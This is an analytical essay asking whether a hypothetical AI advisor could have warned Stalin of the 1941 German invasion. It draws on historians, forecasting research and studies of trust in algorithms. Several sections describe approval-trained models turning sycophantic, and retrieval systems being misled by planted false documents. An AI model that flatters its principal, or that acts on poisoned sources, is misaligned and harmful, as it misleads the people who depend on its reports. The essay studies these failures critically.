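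Stalin had held his opinions for months and had built his foreign policy on them, whereas the people in these experiments had held theirs for minutes, with nothing in their lives depending on them. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved. Their participants could also go home and ask somebody else, but the people around Stalin had good reason to repeat his opinion to him. Leaving aside whether he would have trusted a machine, these differences make a sycophantic AI more likely to have strengthened his conviction than the volunteers'.

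A consumer chatbot also differs from an advisor trained only on Stalin's approval because it learns from many raters. Their opinions on any one subject partly cancel out, so it mostly learns a general habit of agreeing with the user. A user can partly avoid this by asking a neutral question. Stalin's advisor would have learned his particular opinions, and would have answered "provocation" even if he had asked without giving his view.

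Consumer chatbots also have developers who test for sycophancy and lose customers if it becomes embarrassing. Shapira and colleagues work out a correction that would keep approval training from making a model more sycophantic by subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Someone has to tell the system which beliefs are false, so a Soviet engineer in 1941 would have had to label Stalin's view of Hitler as false.

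The number of ratings needed would have limited how far developers could tune an advisor to please Stalin. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot for a single kind of advice. Stalin was busy, and even at 50 pairs of answers a day, he would have needed more than six months to rate that many. With only a few hundred ratings, developers would have needed a strong penalty to keep the advisor stable, which would have kept it closer to the original model.

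Stalin's staff could have rated the advisor's answers on his behalf. They would have had to guess what he would approve of, and wrongly approving a warning was much more dangerous for them than wrongly rejecting one. An advisor trained on their ratings might have been more dismissive of the warnings than Stalin was.

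## Would an AI advisor trained for accuracy have recognised the attack?

An accuracy-trained advisor would have had no reason to flatter Stalin, but it would have read the same contradictory reports as his officials. By 20 June 1941, a careful one could have concluded that an attack was more likely than not. It would have had no good grounds for that conclusion on 1 May, and on 1 June an ultimatum still looked at least as likely. Its conclusion would also have depended on how its predictions were scored in training, because the most obvious method would have led it to trust a German double agent over the best Soviet spies in Berlin.

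### Who told whom

Molotov said after the war that intelligence reports needed checking, but Hill quotes him admitting that too much distrust could easily lead to "the other extreme". One way to avoid both errors is to trace each report to its origin, so that a rumour counts once however many agents repeat it. An AI advisor could have traced a whole year of reports from every service, which no office in Moscow did.

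The ultimatum story reached Moscow from Schulze-Boysen, Harnack and the "Lyceum man", Gavrilov notes, so anyone counting reports would have found three agents in agreement. None of them had access to Hitler's decisions, and Gavrilov says Hitler's circle never discussed an ultimatum as a real plan. Weapons and Warfare adds that Hermann Göring told indiscreet British contacts he had drawn up a list of demands himself. Schulze-Boysen worked in Göring's air ministry, so the British and Soviet versions may both have started with Göring. The three agents may therefore have been relaying only one or two sources, at least one of which was lying.

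Tracing the reports to their sources would also have reduced the number of independent attack warnings. Harnack and Schulze-Boysen belonged to one network, and Sorge mostly repeated what Berlin's envoys told the embassy in Tokyo. But the case for an attack also rested on direct observations, such as border guards seeing German aircraft cross the frontier, so tracing would have weakened it less than the case for an ultimatum.

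The method fails when a sender hides the origin of a report. Churchill attributed decrypted German signals to an invented agent, whose reliability an advisor could not have assessed.

### Scoring spies by their dates

An advisor could also have scored each source's past predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

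Suppose one source gives an 80 per cent chance of invasion on each of five dates, and another gives 10 per cent each time. Four dates pass quietly, and the invasion comes on the fifth:

| Source | Score on each quiet date | Score on the day of the invasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that warns | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| The one that reassures | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The reassuring source has the better average even after missing the invasion, and before the invasion its lead is very large. An advisor trained on this measure in the spring of 1941 might have ranked the "Lyceum man" above Schulze-Boysen only because no attack had come yet.

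The Brier score rightly penalises a source that gives five dates with 80 per cent confidence and is right about only one, but its record on dates should not be treated as its record on everything. Schulze-Boysen was wrong about the ultimatum, but he had also reported on German reconnaissance flights, which Soviet border troops could confirm from their own tally. The Presidential Library lists their summary of violations by foreign aircraft between 10 and 19 June. An advisor that scored his observations separately from his forecasts would have trusted him about preparations while doubting him about German demands. It could also have allowed for changes in the German plan.

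When a predicted date passes, the chance of an attack should fall, but not by much. Suppose an advisor sees a 40 per cent chance of invasion, spread evenly over the eight weeks from early May to the end of June. After four quiet weeks with no other news, its estimate should fall to 25 per cent. The chance for each remaining week rises slightly, from 5 per cent to 6.25, because the first four weeks have been ruled out. Gavrilov thinks the constantly changing dates irritated Stalin, which is understandable, but they gave him no reason to be calmer about the following week.

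### 1 May, 1 June and 20 June

The advisor would have had to weigh three explanations for the German troops: an attack without warning, an ultimatum, or a bluff with no attack planned that summer.

By 1 May the file contained a serious warning. According to Hill, Schulze-Boysen had reported at the end of April that the question of an attack was "firmly decided", matching Harnack's report from the start of the month. Neither man could give a date, and Hitler had settled on 22 June only on 30 April. Greece had just fallen, so the Balkan campaign could still explain many of the troop movements. Hitler's past conduct also left it unclear whether he would make demands before attacking. He had threatened Austria and Czechoslovakia before marching in, but had attacked Norway, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia without first negotiating over demands. A careful advisor could have said that Germany was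 preparing for a possible war in the east, and that demands were somewhat more likely than a surprise attack.

By 1 June the Balkan campaign no longer explained the trains still running east, and Sorge had reported that Berlin expected war in the second half of June. But Soviet military intelligence believed that about as many German divisions faced Britain as faced the Soviet Union. Gavrilov quotes an assessment in which it described Germany as quickly rebuilding its main force in the west for an eventual operation against the British Isles. An advisor could reasonably have discounted the possibility of a bluff and still thought an ultimatum slightly more likely than an attack without one.

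Much of the most famous evidence came only on 21 June, including the deserter Liskow, the warning from the German embassy in Moscow and Sorge's last telegram. But by 20 June Germany had still not answered the TASS communiqué, and Harnack had reported the appointment of officials to run occupied Soviet territory. Gavrilov lists other signs of readiness that Soviet intelligence detected. Germany had moved up bombers and river-crossing equipment, and officers' families had left the border zone. Germany was also sending agents into the Soviet Union with portable radios and instructions to rejoin German troops on Soviet soil when they finished, which implied that German troops were expected to be there.

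Some of the intelligence on file was still reassuring. Military Review, in an anonymous article that should be read with some caution, quotes an intelligence summary the Kiev military district produced that same day. The summary confirmed that German troops were moving to the border, but suggested that one large movement had "some kind of demonstrative purpose" or was part of an exercise.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an advisor might have combined the evidence. Each new estimate weights the previous one by how probable the new evidence is under each explanation.

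| | Attack without demands | Demands first | No attack planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate on 1 May** | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Chance of seeing May's evidence | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| **Estimate on 1 June** | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Chance of German silence after the communiqué | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of seeing June's preparations | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| **Estimate on 20 June** | 73% | 24% | 3% |

The preparations are the strongest evidence against a bluff, and together with the silence they are strong evidence against an ultimatum. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An advisor that shared more of Stalin's scepticism, and began May with 10 per cent for an attack and 55 per cent for an ultimatum, would have reached only 44 per cent for an attack by 20 June, though it would still have put the chance of a bluff at just 5 per cent.

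### What the advisor could not have known

Better reasoning could not have corrected every error in the intelligence. Soviet counts of German tank divisions were especially inaccurate. Military Review writes that at the end of May, military intelligence placed six tank and five motorised divisions between Lublin and Cracow, where German maps show none. Soviet officers kept tracking most of these non-existent units until the war began. They missed many of the real ones, which arrived late and stayed back from the frontier. One tank division's first tanks set out for the border only on the night of 20 June. An advisor looking for a sudden change in the counts would have found very little.

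Historians cannot fully reconstruct the counts for 20 June. Another Military Review article finds no published military intelligence figures for German divisions between 31 May and the evening of 22 June, and suggests that somebody is withholding them. But the Presidential Library lists a map of German troops dated 20 June, so some of the information survives.

An advisor could also have been right about the attack and wrong about where it would come. Reports kept pointing to the south, which fitted Stalin's belief that Hitler wanted Ukraine. By Gavrilov's count, Moscow was sending 23 divisions to the Kiev district in June and nine to the Western district, where the main German attack came. The Soviet command did not fully accept that the main attack was there until the fifth day of the war.

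The biggest gap in Soviet intelligence concerned Hitler's own intentions. Soviet agents in Britain, the United States and Japan could sometimes obtain government documents, and Meltyukhov thinks the services achieved much more there than in Germany. No agent had seen the Barbarossa directive. Meltyukhov also says the other great powers' intelligence services could not give a clear answer about German intentions, so an advisor that claimed to be certain of an attack would have been overconfident, even though it was right.

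### Planted documents and forecasts

Current language models can also be misled by plausible false reports. A model that works with a large file usually relies on a search system to choose the documents it reads. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that standard systems choose documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, and don't penalise plausible ones that are false. If Stalin had asked why German divisions were on his border, such a system would probably have ranked the report from the "Lyceum man" near the top, because it answered exactly that question.

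The paper tests a simple remedy, favouring documents from more reliable kinds of source, but only in cases where the kind of source identifies the false documents. The "Lyceum man" reported to the same NKGB station as Schulze-Boysen, so their reports would have carried the same source label.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) sets a harder problem by planting three different documents that all support the same wrong answer. In one version, every genuine document gets a credibility score of 10 and every planted one gets a 1, to find the best result the method could achieve. In the other, a language model has to work out the scores. Only the second resembles 1941, when nobody could have supplied the correct scores and Stalin would presumably have given Schulze-Boysen a 1.

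Forecasting results are more encouraging, but inconsistent. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy on a standard set of questions about future events was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions. The system did worse than market prices on a harder set. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites other work in which extra training and larger models narrowed but did not close the gap with superforecasters.

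Poor handling of new evidence would have mattered more in June 1941. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a paper on geopolitical forecasting, cites a study that found models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently. In the invented example, June's evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.6. An advisor that multiplied them by only the square root of that, about 2.1, would have reached 55 per cent on 20 June instead of 73.

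These forecasting tests also differ from Stalin's problem because they average over many questions, and on most of them nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. German officials were deliberately supplying Moscow with misleading evidence, and the advisor would have had only one chance to be right in time.

### The problem of hindsight

A current model given the 1941 file would already have been trained on accounts of the invasion, and it could pick out the good sources because historians have identified them. Telling it to forget everything after 20 June does not solve this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. A model might never mention the invasion but still discount the German cover stories because its training data showed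 they were false.

The same objection applies to the percentages in the table. Anyone who now says that June's preparations were eight times as likely before an attack as during a bluff already knows that Germany attacked. It also applies to the published file, which over-represents the reports that proved right, so a fair test would have to include the dull and mistaken ones too.

### How to test it

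Researchers could test this with a model trained only on text from before the invasion. Several historical models now exist, but the training data for most of them ends too early. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on English texts published before 1930, so its data doesn't cover Hitler's years in power. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar Polish project, lists a more suitable family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could give the warnings to a version with a cutoff shortly before June 1941, since its training data would not include the invasion.

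Ranke-4B has only 4 billion parameters, so a wrong answer might reflect its limited ability more than the difficulty of the file. Information from after a model's cutoff can also leak into its training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model's failure to recall events after its cutoff is evidence against leakage only if it can recall earlier ones.

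Researchers could instead disguise the case and use a much stronger current model. They would change the names, map and dates but keep the structure, with a pact, a third country still at war, a growing army on the border and a double agent among the spies. Afterwards they would ask the model which real event the case resembled, and discard its answers if it guessed correctly. They would also need cases where no attack came, such as the British false alarm over Spain in April 1941, because otherwise an advisor that always predicts war would appear accurate.

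Researchers should run each case with and without a note saying the leader is convinced that no attack is coming, using the file as it stood on each of the three dates, and measure how much the model's estimate changes. If the note lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 70 per cent to 50, it has cut the odds by more than half. Some of that change might be reasonable, since a leader may know things his advisor does not. To separate this from deference, researchers could attribute the same opinion to a junior clerk in one version and state in another that the leader has seen nothing beyond the file. They could then repeat the test with an advisor tuned to win the leader's approval.

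The estimates given here for 1941 rest on the documents and on experiments with other tasks, not on a test of this kind. The method is new, and *Time Machine Experiments* describes itself as one of the first attempts to work out how researchers can use historical models to study people today.

### Advice without a date

The advisor could have been useful without naming 22 June. With the invented losses from earlier and the 25 per cent estimate for 1 May, an alert is worthwhile unless it would raise the chance of an attack above 42 per cent. For the 1 June estimate, the limit is 61 per cent. By 20 June the estimate is 73 per cent, and an alert is the better choice even if it makes an attack certain, because the loss would be 60 units with an alert and an expected 73 without one.

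In early May the advisor could have recommended precautions that were useful under all three explanations and hard for Berlin to call a threat, such as spreading out the aircraft in the western border districts. Gavrilov writes that 40 per cent of the air regiments there shared an airfield with another regiment, which put more than 120 aircraft on each of those fields. The districts had only about half the airfields they needed, so this work would have had to start early. The advisor could also have asked Soviet agents to look for crossing equipment and departing families instead of another invasion date.

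By 1 June the advisor could have recommended moving the units assigned to hold the frontier closer to their positions, under cover of exercises. Since it would not have known where the main attack would come, it should also have advised against sending most of the reinforcements to Ukraine. On 20 June it could have recommended a full alert for the frontier units. Gavrilov says they were stationed 10 to 50 kilometres from the border and needed from three to nine hours or more to take up their positions. An order that evening would have given them more than a day to do so.

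## Who would have acted on an unwelcome warning?

Only Stalin could order the whole Red Army to prepare for an invasion. An advisor that recognised by 20 June that an attack was coming would have had to convince him, or reach somebody who could take useful precautions without his consent. A few commanders had limited freedom to do so.

### What the generals asked for

Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, had plenty of time with Stalin. They and Zhukov's first deputy, Nikolai Vatutin, met him on 3, 6 and 9 June for more than four and a half hours in all. *Советские планы ответа на военные приготовления Германии* ("Soviet Plans to Respond to German Military Preparations"), by Vadim Myakota and Sergei Kudryashov (2025), dates these meetings from the register of Stalin's visitors.

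The register lists only names and times, so historians know the generals' requests mostly from later memoirs. Gavrilov, citing unpublished recollections by Zhukov, writes that a few days before the invasion the defence commissariat's leaders asked Stalin to allow the necessary measures. Hill thinks Zhukov quite possibly exaggerated how persistently he contradicted Stalin.

A telegram from the time shows Zhukov enforcing Stalin's policy. Commanders in the Kiev military district had ordered troops to occupy the forward zone along the border. Zhukov told the district to cancel the order because it could provoke the Germans into an armed clash, and he demanded to know who had given it without authority. He may have sympathised with the commanders, but he was waiting for Stalin, and a correct warning sent to Kiev would have had no effect unless Zhukov let the district act on it.

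The generals also had less information than Stalin. In a draft plan of March 1941, the General Staff admitted it had no documentary evidence of German operational plans, as Valery Makovsky notes in *Июнь 1941* ("June 1941"). On 3 June Golikov, the head of military intelligence, asked the NKGB for help determining the total size of the German army and for anything it had on plans to attack the Soviet Union. Stalin was receiving reports from both services.

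Some commanders distrusted the warnings without prompting from the Kremlin. In the early 1950s the General Staff asked surviving officers about their readiness in June 1941. Kuzma Derevyanko, a former deputy head of intelligence in the Baltic district, said the district had received reliable information about the German build-up two or three months before the invasion, but its command had underestimated the threat. As an intelligence officer he had good reason to remember it that way, but he was criticising his own district, not just Stalin.

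### The draft plan of mid-May

The General Staff's boldest response to the German build-up was the plan to strike first. Alexander Vasilevsky, a senior operations officer, wrote it out by hand, and Vatutin edited it. Historians date it to 15 May or later because it gives German positions for that day. Myakota and Kudryashov count at least 68 corrections on its 15 sheets. Neither Timoshenko nor Zhukov signed the plan.

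The plan is good evidence that the staff feared a surprise attack, but much weaker evidence that Stalin rejected any proposal. Myakota and Kudryashov find no archival proof that he discussed the plan, though they think Vatutin may have described its main ideas to him on 19 May, when the three generals spent almost an hour in his office. Zhukov's supposed testimony that Stalin rejected the idea dates from after the war.

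Vatutin also added a request to start building fortifications on the Hungarian border in 1942. Myakota and Kudryashov therefore suggest that the drafters may not have had 1941 in mind. Myakota works in the Russian defence ministry's archive, and the article defends the view that the Soviet Union planned no aggression. But the handwriting and missing signatures support its narrower claim that the document was a working draft.

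Generals who believed a warning could still have acted on it disastrously. If Stalin had approved an attack in May 1941, the result might have been worse than what happened in June. Myakota and Kudryashov call the idea of quickly destroying the German army completely unrealistic. Hill compares the proposed attack with the Soviet offensive near Kharkov in May 1942, which came just before a planned German offensive and arguably helped it.

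### The night of 21–22 June

On the evening of 21 June, Timoshenko and Zhukov brought Stalin a draft order for the frontier troops to take up their positions. According to Ziemke, Stalin treated a German deserter's story as a possible provocation and substituted a weaker order. Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin asked the Politburo what to do, and nobody answered.

In Directive No. 1, Timoshenko and Zhukov warned the border districts that the Germans might attack on 22 or 23 June. They ordered troops to man the firing points on the frontier secretly during the night, disperse the aircraft before dawn and bring all units to combat readiness. But they also told them not to respond to any provocation that could cause serious complications, and to take no other measures without special orders. Commanders therefore could not carry out the full plan for covering the border, and they had to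 decide under fire whether an attack was a provocation or an invasion.

The order also travelled slowly:

| Time (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00.30 | Moscow finishes sending the directive, according to Zhukov |
| 01.30 | The district headquarters have it |
| 02.25–02.35 | The Western district sends it to its three armies |
| 04.00 | Germany attacks |
| 05.25 | The Western district orders its armies to fight |

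The Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)* lists the coded telegram that the Western district sent to its 3rd, 4th and 10th Armies. The 3rd and 4th had time only for preliminary orders, and the 10th received the directive after the fighting had started. Units that needed several hours to reach their positions had half an hour at best.

Some headquarters made the order more cautious as they passed it on. The Baltic district told its armies not to issue live ammunition and not to open fire if the Germans acted provocatively. When Mikhail Shumilov, a corps commander there, reported the German attack, his army commander again told him not to shoot, but Shumilov's troops fired back without permission.

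The Politburo seems the least likely of these readers to have acted. Its members could in theory have overruled Stalin, but they did not, even after the disaster. When Minsk fell at the end of June, Stalin briefly withdrew from his duties. Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member, recalled that they drove to Stalin's house and asked him to lead a new defence committee.

### The navy's alert

The navy commissar, Nikolai Kuznetsov, got his fleets ready sooner. By his own account, he had introduced three levels of readiness, moved the fleets to the second on 19 June and ordered the highest shortly before midnight on 21 June, after Timoshenko told him that an attack was possible. He also telephoned the fleets without waiting for the telegram. Anatoly Lifshits, who learned about the system at naval school, told Centropa, an oral-history archive, that Kuznetsov needed to broadcast only one word, while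 army generals wrote long messages that others had to decode.

The destroyer Gnevny hit a mine and sank on 23 June, so Lifshits was too generous in crediting the system with saving every warship in the first days of the war. The Germans attacked the navy far less heavily than the army, so the comparison cannot show that a one-word order would have saved the frontier divisions. But those divisions lost hours that night while staffs drafted, encoded and decoded a long message.

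Kuznetsov was no better than Golikov at contradicting Stalin. Myakota and Kudryashov find that he too adapted his intelligence reports to Stalin's opinion and dismissed much of the information as disinformation. But he had prepared precautions that he could order quickly, without anyone having to be sure that war was coming.

### What earlier action could have changed

The Germans gained a great deal from the first few hours. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history, they had taken every bridge over the border rivers between the Baltic and the Carpathians by the time Moscow ordered a counter-attack, and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. The air force of the Western district lost 738 aircraft that day, 528 of them on the ground. Guarding or blowing up the bridges, issuing ammunition and dispersing aircraft would have taken hours or days.

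Assembling the main army would have taken weeks. Makovsky gives the number of rifle divisions from the interior that could reach their assigned areas by the 5th, 10th, 20th and 35th day of mobilisation. Counting back from the invasion gives a rough idea of how soon Stalin would have had to act:

| Mobilisation begins | Rifle divisions in place by 22 June |
|---|---|
| 17 June | 17 |
| 12 June | 24 |
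| 2 June | 46 |
| 18 May | 75 |

In the invented example of the accuracy-trained advisor, the chance of an attack on 18 May was between 25 and 37 per cent. Stalin would have had to order general mobilisation, the measure most likely to alarm Berlin, on a warning that was more likely wrong than right.

Stalin refused to mobilise openly, but he allowed the army to call up more than 802,000 reservists under the pretext of training. The troop movements needed 939 trains, but the railways were still running to a peacetime timetable. When Germany attacked, 83 trains had arrived, 455 were on the way and 401 had not been loaded. A stronger warning in early June might have persuaded Stalin to speed up these trains, even without open mobilisation.

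Historians disagree about how much alerting the frontier troops would have achieved. Vasilevsky thought the General Staff's mistakes about timing would not have mattered much if Stalin had put the existing plan into effect in time, but Vasilevsky had helped write that plan and was defending his own work. Myakota and Kudryashov make the more modest claim that a timely alert would have prevented heavy losses. Of the 108 divisions assigned to cover the border, only about 40 could resist in the first hours.

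Makovsky thinks the plan itself was badly flawed. The strongest Soviet forces stood in two bulges around Białystok and Lwów, and the Germans meant to attack at the base of each bulge and cut those forces off. An alert that sent more troops forward could have exposed more of them to encirclement. Hill points out that the second line of troops may have escaped the fate of the first because it was too far back to help. Even Zhukov admitted after the war that the Red Army was too weak to stop the first massed attacks.

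Measures that did not move large forces towards the border would therefore have been the surest to help. They could have saved aircraft and bridges and given the frontier units time to load their weapons, but they would not have stopped the invasion.

### Why advisors echo their rulers

Fear explains some of the silence around Stalin, but the economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that subordinates can have reason to echo even a superior who wants the truth. In his model, the superior cannot observe the truth, so he judges a subordinate's report by comparing it with his own information. The subordinate has some idea of what the superior thinks and shifts his report towards it. The superior can reduce this by making pay depend less on the evaluation, but then the subordinate has less reason to put effort into gathering information.

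A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to reassure Stalin can be. An official thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely. He expects Stalin to approve of a warning with a probability of 10 per cent, and of a reassuring report with a probability of 90 per cent. Let A be the value to him of Stalin's approval today, and R the value of being proved right later. A warning is then worth 0.1A + 0.6R to him, and a reassuring report 0.9A + 0.4R, so he will warn only if R is more than four times A. If he becomes 80 per cent sure of an attack, R still has to be more than a third larger than A. An official who might die before he was proved right would put a low value on R.

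Prendergast wrote about firms, where the penalty for disagreeing is usually a smaller bonus. Before 22 June, Stalin had no outcome to compare the reports with and everyone knew his opinion, so Prendergast's assumptions fit the Kremlin fairly well. His remedy does not, because Stalin could not credibly promise that an unwelcome report would have no consequences for whoever wrote it.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why a ruler might choose poor advisors. A competent minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, so he is more dangerous if he turns disloyal. Insecure dictators therefore prefer mediocre but loyal people. Stalin's choice of Golikov to replace Proskurov looks like an example, but his choice of the exceptionally able Zhukov does not. Perhaps Stalin tolerated competence where he needed it, and thought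 he could analyze intelligence himself.

An AI advisor might not solve this problem. It could be competent without wanting to rule, but the people who built and maintained it could have ambitions, and they would know how to change what Stalin read. He would have had the same reason to prefer loyal engineers to competent ones.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may worsen autocrats' self-deception. People under repression hide what they think, so a system trained on what they say and do learns a false picture. The ruler acts on that picture, his actions shape the next round of data, and the system's output appears to confirm his beliefs. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts also find that censorship and repression distort the data AI depends on, but they add that a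 regime can draw on data from freer countries.

A frightened bureaucracy produced Golikov's summaries, and a system trained on them would have learned the same caution. Schulze-Boysen and Harnack wrote from Berlin and had little to fear from Stalin. An advisor that read their original messages could have avoided some of the distortion, as long as nobody in Moscow had edited them.

### A machine that nobody can shoot

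An AI advisor would not have shared Fitin's fear, so it could have answered when Stalin asked on 17 June whether Germany was really going to attack. In the simplified example, training for accuracy means setting A to zero, while training for approval means setting R to zero.

Stalin could still have replaced the advisor. Suppose engineers can produce several versions of it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of interpreting a warning as a provocation. If he discards every version that predicts an attack, he will find one that agrees with him after three or four tries on average. Stopping there gives him a yes-man, even if no version flatters him or learns what he likes.

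Fear of Stalin would not have affected the advisor itself, but it would have affected the people who built and ran it. The engineers could be shot, so they might have tested the advisor before he saw it and changed any answer that seemed dangerous. A clerk who decided which reports to enter would have been tempted to leave out unwelcome ones for the same reason.

Stalin might also have suspected that foreigners had compromised the advisor. He asked Fitin what kind of man had supplied the warning from Berlin, and he would surely have asked the same about a machine's sources. The question would have been sensible, because German intelligence was planting documents in Soviet files. But he could have used it to dismiss any answer he disliked, especially if the system had learned from British newspapers or contained foreign parts.

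The AI advisor might have helped most by protecting Stalin's officials. Fitin could have reported the advisor's estimate, say a 73 per cent chance of an attack, without giving his own opinion. That would probably still have been dangerous, but less so than contradicting Stalin in person.

### Would officers have believed it?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether professionals accept a machine's advice over their own judgement. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. If Soviet staff officers had behaved the same way, many would have ignored the advisor even without pressure from Stalin.

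Civil servants do not seem especially deferential to machines either. In a 2023 study in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 of them a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A national scandal shortly before the experiment, over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, may have made officials more careful than usual.

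Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. Officers who had taken one short course on the advisor might have been its least critical users.

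Trusting an advisor too much can do harm. In a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues put deliberate errors into a language model's advice on three of six cases. The doctors who saw the faulty advice made worse diagnoses than those who saw correct advice, although all had been trained to use AI. An AI advisor that wrongly predicted an attack on 15 May could have misled capable generals in the same way.

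None of these experiments included a superior who had already announced the answer he considered correct and could have the participants shot. Zhukov had such a superior, so he might have believed the machine completely and still sent the same telegram to Kiev.

### For Stalin alone, or for the General Staff too?

Stalin would almost certainly have wanted to be the only person who saw the advisor's assessments. Restricting them would have protected the Soviet agents in Berlin, since fewer people would have known what they reported, and it would have stopped a nervous general from starting a war by accident. But it would also have let Stalin suppress any assessment he disliked, because Timoshenko and Zhukov could not have argued from a report they had never seen.

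If the assessments had also gone to the General Staff, its officers would have had the Berlin evidence that Golikov was still requesting on 3 June. They could have compared it with the border troops' observations and asked Stalin for specific measures. A shared estimate might also have made it easier for the generals to disagree with him, because each would have known that the others had read the same figure. Those in his office on 21 June may have stayed silent partly because nobody wanted to speak first.

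Sharing the machine's assessments more widely would also have been risky. Generals who were convinced of an attack in mid-May might have pressed harder for a first strike that the army could not carry out. Because everyone would have relied on the same machine, a planted document that misled it would have misled the whole command. Stalin, who had killed much of the army's leadership a few years earlier over plots that did not exist, might also have seen a second set of readers as the start of a conspiracy.

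Stalin might have accepted a narrower arrangement, in which the General Staff received the advisor's assessments and a short list of precautions he had approved beforehand. If the estimated chance of an attack passed 30 per cent, for example, the districts would disperse their aircraft and issue ammunition. Moving troops into the forward zone would still need his order. Kuznetsov's readiness levels worked roughly this way, though a person decided when to raise them.

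Stalin would have had to agree to this in the winter or early spring, before he received an unwelcome estimate. He could have cancelled it at any time, but only by giving an order to stand down, and Timoshenko and Zhukov would have known which assessment he was overruling.
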